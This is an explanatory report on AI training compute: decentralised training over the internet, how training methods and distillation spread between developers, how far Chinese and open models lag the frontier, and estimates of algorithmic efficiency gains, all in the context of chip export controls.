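A developer without chips can rent them by the hour. Cruz's *Orion-100B* gives mid-2026 prices of about $50 an hour for a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips and $1.25 for a single A100, a data-centre chip from 2020. A million dollars rents nine of the B200 servers for 90 days, enough for about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the same price, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $190 million, but would need some 1,800 servers at once over the same 90 days. Chips are scarce enough that hourly prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

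Owners also resell or rent out older chips when they buy new ones. These chips are cheap to obtain, but the same amount of computing can cost more on them than on newer chips. An A100 counts as about 0.32 of an H100, so at Cruz's prices an hour of H100-equivalent computing costs about $4 on A100s and $2.75 on B200s.

### Why training needs fast links

Developers usually divide the training text among groups of chips that each hold a copy of the model, a method called data parallelism. Each group uses its own text to calculate a correction to every parameter. The groups then average their corrections, which keeps the copies identical, and start on the next batch of text.

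This exchange is easy inside a data centre and very hard over the internet. Connections between servers in a single cluster can carry 800 gigabits per second, according to Prime Intellect, a company that trains models across scattered chips. Connections between distant sites carry between 0.2 and 100 gigabits per second, and a home connection typically uploads at about 0.06.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, as an example. Sending one round of corrections at 32 bits each and receiving the average would take about eight days over a home connection. Training took about 235,000 rounds, so the transfers alone would take more than 5,000 years.

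DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. Each site trains its own copy for H steps without contacting the others. Then the sites compare where they started with where they ended up:

**shared correction = average over all sites of (parameters before − parameters after H steps)**

An "outer" optimiser applies this correction to the shared model, with some momentum from earlier rounds, and every site starts again from the result. The momentum matters because simply averaging the sites' parameters gives a much worse model. DiLoCo lost only a little quality at H = 500, which cuts the traffic 500-fold. In the DeepSeek example, this reduces the transfer time from 5,000 years to about ten years. Sending 4-bit corrections instead of 32-bit ones reduces it to about 16 months, and a connection eight times faster would reduce it to two months.

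Later versions also reduce the waiting. Streaming DiLoCo divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges them at different times while training continues. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team let sites train at their own pace. Once a minimum number of sites are ready, a central program collects their fragments and gives more weight to those from sites that have processed more text. A site that breaks down misses some rounds and resumes with the current parameters when it returns.

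Google wanted this mainly for reliability, because in a very large cluster some chip is nearly always failing. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, ordinary training spent 40% of the available computing time on useful work, even when it could carry on without the failed chips. Splitting the chips into 16 independent groups raised that share to 86%. Large companies therefore have their own reasons to develop methods that smaller organizations can use to combine scattered chips.

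### One company's sites and everybody's chips

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large cloud companies that spread a training run over several of their own data centres from communities that train over the internet with no central control. The first kind is close to ordinary practice. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 GPUs in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96% of the speed it got in a single data centre. Google DeepMind (2026) used a method called Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites. Each site would be large and easy to find, but an inspector who looked at only one would greatly underestimate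 the size of the run.

Community training is more directly relevant to the claim that GPUs are everywhere, and its biggest advance of 2026 came in March. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that anyone with the right hardware could help train. A blockchain-based system tested each participant's corrections to the model, used the best ones and paid for them. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, and about 17 contributed in an average round.

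Their method exchanges corrections rarely and also compresses them. A participant sends only the 64 largest corrections from each block of 4,096 and adds the rest to the next round's. Each correction sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, or 146-fold. With 20 participants, each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, over connections no faster than 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads.

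Lidin and colleagues compared the result with earlier internet-trained models and with Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which came from a single cluster. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. The FLOP figures follow from the rule of six operations per parameter per token:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
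| Consilience (first run) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| LLaMA-2-70B (one cluster) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B did slightly worse than LLaMA-2-70B on some other tests, but it was trained on only about half as much text. The models' training data also differed in content, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training over the internet. It does show that training over slow links doesn't necessarily ruin a model of this size. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) judged that users would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026. Its training also used only about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute.

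Covenant-72B did not run on ordinary people's computers either. Every participant needed at least eight B200s, because each had to hold the whole model. Cruz's team at the company Macrocosmos instead split a 100-billion-parameter model, Orion-100B, into 16 parts, so that a participant needed only one A100. The chips then had to constantly exchange intermediate results, which the team compressed 64-fold. The 48 chips were spread across five American data centres and trained about 65% as fast as they would have in one place.

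Orion-100B was a two-day test on 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of the number used to train Covenant-72B. At the speed it reached, the network would need almost four years to match that number. Cruz's team plans to add gaming cards and untrusted participants later, which will make training across scattered chips harder.

### How far training over the internet can grow

Epoch AI expects slow connections to be less of an obstacle than a shortage of chips. It estimates that the compute used in decentralised training runs grew about 20-fold a year between 2020 and 2025, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, around mid-2031. To stay on trend, a public run would have to reach roughly 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, about 20 times Covenant-72B's compute. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network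 on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the network behind Covenant-72B had announced a trillion-parameter model. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take about 200 times Covenant-72B's compute.

Such growth is easier from a tiny base, so Epoch AI also looked at how much hardware volunteers and investors have assembled before. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second, enough for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a 100-day run. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money could pay for an AI site capable of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin's chips can't train models, but the network shows how much people will invest when they can earn money by taking part. Epoch AI concludes from these cases that the largest training networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold,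 and that they are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

Quality also falls as the number of sites grows. With DiLoCo, going from one site to eight lowers quality about as much as losing a third of the training compute. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to get the same result. This extends the trend a long way, and newer methods may do better. *SPICE* (2026) limits the loss of quality as participants are added by having each one exchange fewer numbers with more partners.

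By the same extrapolation, a developer trying to hide a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP by spreading it over 50 sites would need about 2.1 times as much compute, or 70,000 H100s instead of 32,500. Each site would have 1,400 chips and draw about 2 megawatts, far less than the 100-megawatt data centres that are easiest to spot. But the chips would cost about $1.7 billion at $25,000 each, and someone would have to buy them without attracting attention. Controls on chip sales would therefore still work against a developer who could evade inspections of data centres.

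### What scattered chips are good for now

Yudkowsky's phrase is accurate for running a finished model. A gaming card with 32 GB of memory can run an open-weight model of about 25 billion parameters stored at one byte per parameter, and a small company can rent a server to run a larger model.

It also holds for adapting a model, and reinforcement learning suits scattered chips particularly well. In this method, a model produces many attempted answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which chips can do separately, even with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run used more than 800 groups of chips this way to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model.

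Small clusters are useful for research too. The university's 256 H100s could train a billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens in about 20 minutes, so researchers could try some 6,500 variations in 90 days. Not every method that works in a small model works in a large one, but many researchers could still look for better methods if large clusters were limited.

Scattered chips still can't train frontier models. Better methods are the most likely way for this to change, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. A network that paid participants as well as Bitcoin does could also attract professional investors with their own data centres, though a government could find these investors more easily than it could find volunteers. A slump in demand for AI could have a similar effect by leaving cloud companies with idle chips to rent out cheaply. Epoch AI expects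 decentralised runs to stay behind the frontier, but not very far behind, and points out that rules enforced through large data centres can't be enforced on models small enough to train this way.

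## How training methods spread from one developer to another

The leading American laboratories publish far less about their best models today than they did in 2022, when Yudkowsky wrote that researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. Other developers have kept catching up anyway, usually within about a year. Besides reading papers, they can study released models, hire people who know a method, work it out themselves once they hear it is possible, train on a rival model's answers, or steal it.

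### How a method reaches other developers

A paper published with code lets other developers use its method without asking permission. A year after Google DeepMind researchers published the DiLoCo training method, Prime Intellect used its own open-source version to train the model INTELLECT-1.

When a developer releases a model's parameters, other developers can build on the finished model, and the technical report that usually comes with it explains how the developer made it. In January 2025 DeepSeek further trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models to reason, and so got capable small models without paying for their original training.

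Staff who change employers take with them know-how that papers leave out. Two of the three founders of the French developer Mistral AI had worked on Meta's first Llama model. They left in 2023, and in July 2024 Mistral released a model that Epoch AI scores about as high as the one Meta had released a day earlier. Staff also move to the richest laboratories, which can pay more. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

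Sometimes a method spreads just because others learn that it works. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although they had little public information about it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory succeeds, others know that the effort is worthwhile.

A developer can also question a rival's model and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this. Theft is harder to document because victims may not notice or report it. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and the software that runs its training clusters.

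If a leading developer stopped publishing, its future methods would stay out of papers, but those it had already published would remain available. If it also kept its parameters private, outsiders couldn't study the inner workings of its new models. Staff could still leave and take their knowledge with them, and thieves would have more to gain. Rivals could also keep imitating and distilling its models for as long as it sold access to them, because customers can see what a model does and save its answers. To prevent that, the developer would have to keep the model to itself or offer it only to customers it trusts.

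Even complete secrecy would not stop other developers from finding the same method independently. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that American companies had already discovered some of the techniques DeepSeek published but kept them secret.

### What developers still publish

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back generative AI papers for six months if it considered them strategic. Companies also disclose less about individual models. Epoch AI lists the training compute of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, all closed models from late 2025, as "Unknown", but gives figures for open-weight models from the same months, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7. Outsiders can estimate training compute from the numbers of parameters and training tokens, so the gaps suggest that the companies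 kept those numbers private.

Some companies that used to release their models' parameters have become more cautious. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", but in April 2026 Meta offered its new model, Muse Spark, only through its own servers. Meta says it plans to release open versions eventually. Alibaba has also kept some of its best models closed.

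Some developers are sharing their models and training methods. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success, and OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. Google published Decoupled DiLoCo in 2026. Laboratories seem most secretive about how they train their best models and more willing to share work on infrastructure or smaller models.

Open models also have many users, which gives their developers a reason to keep releasing them. In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among hundreds of models, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

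### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to trade and had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022. In December 2024 DeepSeek released the parameters of V3, a general language model, with a detailed technical report, but not the training data. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, which saves most of the arithmetic. In the report, DeepSeek also explained how it shrank the data that the model keeps in memory while generating text, did much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, and arranged the work so that chips could calculate while they exchanged data.

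On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had shown the first model of this kind, o1-preview, 130 days earlier, but had hidden the model's full reasoning and had not explained how to train it. DeepSeek's report gave a recipe based on reinforcement learning. A program scores a group of attempts at the same problem, for example by checking the final answer to a mathematical question, and each attempt becomes more or less likely according to its advantage:

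**advantage = (score of the attempt − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores**

If two of eight attempts are right, and right attempts score 1 while wrong ones score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right attempts get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Earlier methods often used a second large model to predict how well an attempt should do. Comparing attempts with each other removes the need for that model, which saves memory and computing.

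R1 scored 139 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. That was above o1-preview's 135 but below the 142 of the full o1, which OpenAI had released in December.

DeepSeek reports that training V3 took 2,788,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China with slower links between chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.576 million. The chip-hour count is plausible, because Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP for the run implies that the chips averaged 34% of their 16-bit peak, an ordinary rate for a large run.

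The $5.576 million covers only V3's official training run, not R1's additional training, earlier experiments, salaries, data or the cost of owning a data centre. According to CSIS, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on servers, about 290 times as much. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the servers could do many other jobs. A company that already has the training method might repeat the run for several million dollars, but developing the method cost far more.

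Others soon confirmed that the methods worked. Within a week of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley spent less than $30 to reproduce its central effect in a small model that learned to solve number puzzles. By March, university researchers had reproduced other results from the two reports, and American companies were adapting DeepSeek's techniques for their own models. The Chinese company had developed these techniques under export controls, and its better-equipped American rivals could use them almost immediately.

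Many commentators concluded that export controls on chips were pointless, since DeepSeek had nearly matched OpenAI with weaker chips. V3's final run needed roughly a thirtieth of the 10^26 FLOP in the earlier worked example, so a limit on the largest clusters would not have stopped it. Once DeepSeek published its methods, anyone with about 2,000 H800s could attempt a similar run.

CSIS draws a different conclusion. DeepSeek bought its H800s legally, in the year before Washington closed the loophole that allowed their sale, so V3 is weak evidence of what a company could do without them. Many of DeepSeek's techniques worked around the H800's slow links, which suggests that the controls had hindered it. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money, but the embargo on advanced chips. CSIS also argues that better methods don't make chips less valuable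 to frontier developers. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says that companies spend the savings on training smarter models.

The two readings are compatible if they concern different goals. DeepSeek showed that chip controls could not stop a skilled follower from reaching a level of ability the leaders had reached months earlier, but not that the follower could take the lead. It later failed to complete a training run for R2 on Huawei's chips, which suggests that hardware still limited it.

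### Training on a rival's answers

In distillation, a developer chooses questions, has a stronger model answer them, and trains its own model on the answers, including worked reasoning if it can obtain it, whereas ordinary training uses text that people or programs happened to produce. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens of text are enough to distil R1, roughly 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3.

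The result depends on the size of the student. When DeepSeek trained Alibaba's models on R1's answers, the larger ones came close to R1, but the smallest fell far behind. AIME is a mathematics competition and GPQA a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
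| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Distilled models may also do better on familiar benchmarks than in real work. Reasoning across many kinds of task still seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning, and the follower needs its own chips for that. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold. In the waiting-time model, a follower with a tenth of the required compute would wait about 20 months at the rates in the first case. If distillation cut the requirement to a third, the follower would wait about 10 months.

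American developers complained about distillation throughout 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign in June and named seven Chinese laboratories in September. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) puts one Alibaba operation at 151 million exchanges.

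Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, made similar accusations against six companies that month. Their joint advisory (2026) describes distillation as the "critical core" of these companies' development and calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the value of the data.

The advisory lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of them, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after the first versions of both and could have contributed only to later updates. The accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3 fits the release dates better, but those dates make it unlikely that distillation explains the whole model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so Fable's answers can only have influenced the last stages of K3's training.

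*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the AI company SenseTime, as saying that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate when developers use it on their own models, but complains that rivals broke its terms of use and evaded its ban on customers in China. Neither side has shown how much the practice matters. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures count exchanges but don't measure distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole.

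Copying of any kind also leaves a follower some distance behind, because the follower has to work out what the leader did and then train a new model, which may take three months, while the leader moves on. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that copying can't replace research. Leaders can also copy followers, especially when the followers' models are open.

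### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure how far a model lags behind the leaders by finding when a leading model first reached the same score. Some compare open-weight models with closed ones, and others compare Chinese models with American ones. The results overlap because the best open models are now mostly Chinese.

Besides Epoch AI, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the gap, both in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and in a test of hacking skills, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4, which Digital Watch covers in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran their own benchmarks for SemiAnalysis in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*.

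| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | Published October 2025 | About 3 months on average |
| AISI | Open and closed models | Late 2025 | 4 to 8 months |
| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
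| AISI | Open and closed models, hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Open and closed models, work as agents | November 2025 to mid-2026 | 4.8 to 6 months |

Some of these measurements suggest that followers are catching up faster. The gap AISI measured in hacking ability was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, about half as long as in the previous generation. They found that the time roughly halved again with models that work as agents. Epoch AI's figures for open models show no such decline.

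Kimi K3 revived the argument in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparison of front-end programming. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it did significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at least four months behind overall and probably six, and noted that by an unofficial estimate its score on Epoch AI's index was exactly what the Chinese trend predicted.

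By autumn, reports disagreed about whether China was closing the AI gap with the US. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the smallest on record. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect.

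A small gap in scores can correspond to a long delay. In early 2026, open models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about 5% of the leaders' scores. OpenAI took more than eight months to gain that much between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag also depends on whether it is measured backward or forward, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Measured back from January 2025, it was four months, the age of o1-preview, which R1 had passed. Measured forward from the release of the full o1 in December 2024, it was more than seven months, because the first Chinese model in Epoch AI's data to beat o1 was Alibaba's Qwen3 of July 2025.

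Comparing release dates also leaves out the delay between training a model and releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic released Fable 114 days after it finished training the underlying model. If a follower released a matching model four months after Fable's release, as soon as the model was ready, the real gap between the two would be almost eight months.

### Testing "two years, five actors" on GPT-4

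Nobody can yet test Yudkowsky's prediction on an AI able to destroy the world, but GPT-4 offers a rough substitute. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and it scores 125.8 on Epoch AI's index. By March 2025 eight other developers had a model with a higher score. The first such model from each is:

| Developer | Model | Released | Score | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 132.3 | not known |
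| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 126.6 | not known |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 127.8 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 128.3 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| xAI | Grok-2 | August 2024 | 130.4 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 129.3 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | December 2024 | 130.8 | 9.3 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 136.5 | 3.4 × 10^24 |

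The fifth developer reached GPT-4's score after 17 months, so on these scores developers caught up slightly faster than Yudkowsky predicted. But most of the differences are within the margin of error. GPT-4's true score could be as high as 130.4, and by March 2025 only Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek had models whose whole error range lay above that. That makes four developers that had matched GPT-4 on the strict count, compared with eight on the loose count.

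Microsoft trained Phi-4 with less than a twentieth of GPT-4's compute. Phi-4 has only 14 billion parameters, so even actors with little computing power can run it on a good gaming graphics card.

Microsoft was hardly an independent follower, though, because it was OpenAI's main investor and trained Phi-4 partly on text that OpenAI's models had written. OpenAI also sold access to GPT-4, so every rival could study it. A laboratory that believed its AI could destroy the world might tell nobody about it. Its rivals would then have no answers from that AI to train their own models on, and perhaps no proof that such a system was possible.

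Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI also made GPT-4 easy to catch up with by focusing for the next year and a half on making it cheaper and faster. OpenAI had finished training the model in August 2022, 218 days before releasing it. If the two years start then, the fifth developer caught up almost exactly on Yudkowsky's schedule, although the followers had also finished their models some time before releasing them.

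The largest training runs may now use more than 200 times as much compute as GPT-4 did. Far fewer than eight companies can pay for a run of that size, so fewer could match the next dangerous ability at first. Those companies would probably need less than two years to match it, since the best open models in 2026 trailed the leaders by months.

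## How much computing power better methods save, and for whom

How soon a follower catches up depends on how fast better methods reduce the computing power needed to train an equally capable model. Estimates of that rate range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers measure different things. Developers also benefit unequally, since some improvements mainly help those with large clusters and others mainly help those who can copy from a larger model.

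### How researchers measure efficiency

A new method's efficiency gain is the compute the old method needs for a given result, divided by the compute the new one needs. If a model took 10^25 FLOP to train last year and an equally good one takes 2.5 × 10^24 this year, the gain is fourfold.

The simplest way to measure progress is to choose a level of ability and track the smallest training run that has reached it. This requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. But few models perform at any given level, so a single unusual model can distort the result. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

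Researchers can also fit a formula to many models at once:

**score = k × log₁₀(training compute) + b**

Here k is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds, and b reflects the quality of the developer's methods and data. If better methods add 10 points in a year, they reduce the compute needed for the same score tenfold when k is 10, but a hundredfold when k is 5. In 2025, Anson Ho of Epoch AI and his colleagues used this approach to estimate a sixfold saving a year, with an interval of 2 to 50. They estimated k from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

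Experiments give researchers more control, because they can train the same model with and without a particular improvement. But few researchers can afford to do this with large models, and an improvement that saves little computing power in a small model may save much more in a large one.

### The usual estimate of threefold a year

For some time the standard figure came from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the study found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3). That means the requirement fell 2.7-fold a year (interval 1.8 to 6.3), which most writers round to three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites a 2024 estimate of two- to sixfold a year.

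The estimate is less certain than that interval suggests. Epoch AI says that with updated data, the interval widens to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. The study also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, objected that this assumption could badly bias the result, and Ho concedes that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

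The 2024 study also covers only pre-training, the main stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, when developers later teach the model to follow instructions and reason. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some tests. As of February 2026, Ho's best guess for all training is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

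### Savings that grow with the size of the run

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which methods had produced the gains. They trained small language models of up to 29 million parameters, removing one improvement at a time. Most improvements saved less than half the compute on their own. Together they cut compute 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the individual savings.

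The researchers then compared two architectures at different sizes. Before 2017, many language models used an LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The Transformer, which has since replaced it, lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 1/29 to reach a higher one.

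Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023:

| Change | Estimated saving at that scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7-fold |
| Other changes | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The first two changes save more in larger runs, and on a logarithmic scale they account for 88% of the total saving. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total saving could be only about 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law would give over the same period.

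These figures depend on extrapolating the trend about 100,000-fold beyond the LSTM experiments, which stopped below 10^17 FLOP. The researchers also did not run their own experiments on training data. Their total is less than a sixth of the 22,000-fold gain they attribute to Ho's 2024 study, so they may have missed some important improvements.

If better methods save more computing power at larger scales, large developers have gained far more from them than small developers have. But this disadvantage applies only to very small developers. A university's 256 H100s can perform 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days, about 60 times as much as the typical 2023 training run used, so the university gets nearly the full benefit of using a Transformer.

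A university that switches from an LSTM to a Transformer still needs as much computing power as a leader that switched years ago. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger Transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token. The series appears to get 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but it stays twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers throughout. A follower trying to match a recent model benefits only from methods discovered since that model was built, so historical rates measured against old architectures are too high for estimating the follower's savings.

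New methods could widen the gap between leaders and followers even when both can use them. Suppose a leader can spend 10^26 FLOP on a training run and a follower 10^24. If both adopt a published method that multiplies the leader's effective compute by ten but the follower's by only two, the leader's advantage grows from 100-fold to 500-fold.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, also found evidence that the best models depend mainly on compute. Across 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they attributed 80–90% of the best models' performance to the amount of compute used to train them. Methods shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given level of performance 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of that period, or very roughly 3.4-fold a year. Over the same time, the compute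 used to train the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold.

### Savings from better data

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training text, and Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of it does. Developers used to train on largely unsorted web pages, but they now filter their data heavily, generate some of it with AI and pay experts to write more. Epoch AI finds this a plausible explanation for much of the progress. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. The two models' designs don't seem different enough to explain a gain that large.

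In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data reduced the computing power needed 12-fold compared with the oldest, while the newest recipe reduced it only 3.7-fold. Changing both together reduced it about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying the two separate savings would give.

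Better data may be especially useful to developers with few chips. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little room to store what it learns, so it benefits a lot from carefully selected text. A very large model can absorb more text of mixed quality, and filtering too strictly may leave it short of material. Anyone can also download public collections that are already filtered, though the text that companies buy from experts is harder to get.

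The experiment probably understates recent progress. It left out post-training, text written by AI and material from paid experts, and its models were too small to benefit fully from some newer designs. Patel and Han themselves note that much of the past two years' progress came from reinforcement learning.

The small program nanochat provides a more concrete check. It can train a model as good as GPT-2 for $73, whereas training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical blog post, divides the roughly 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from fitting the software to the hardware, and 8-fold from better data. The split is a guess by someone who admits they have no experience of training language models. But if the hardware figure is about right, methods and data together cut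 the cost 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year.

### Savings from copying a larger model

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, measured how quickly developers matched an existing model with less compute, by any means. This is closer to what a follower needs to know. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them.

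For models from 2023 to 2025, the weighted average of these lines was a saving of about 60-fold a year, and the median was 16-fold. Scher expected a 20-fold saving the following year and gave an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

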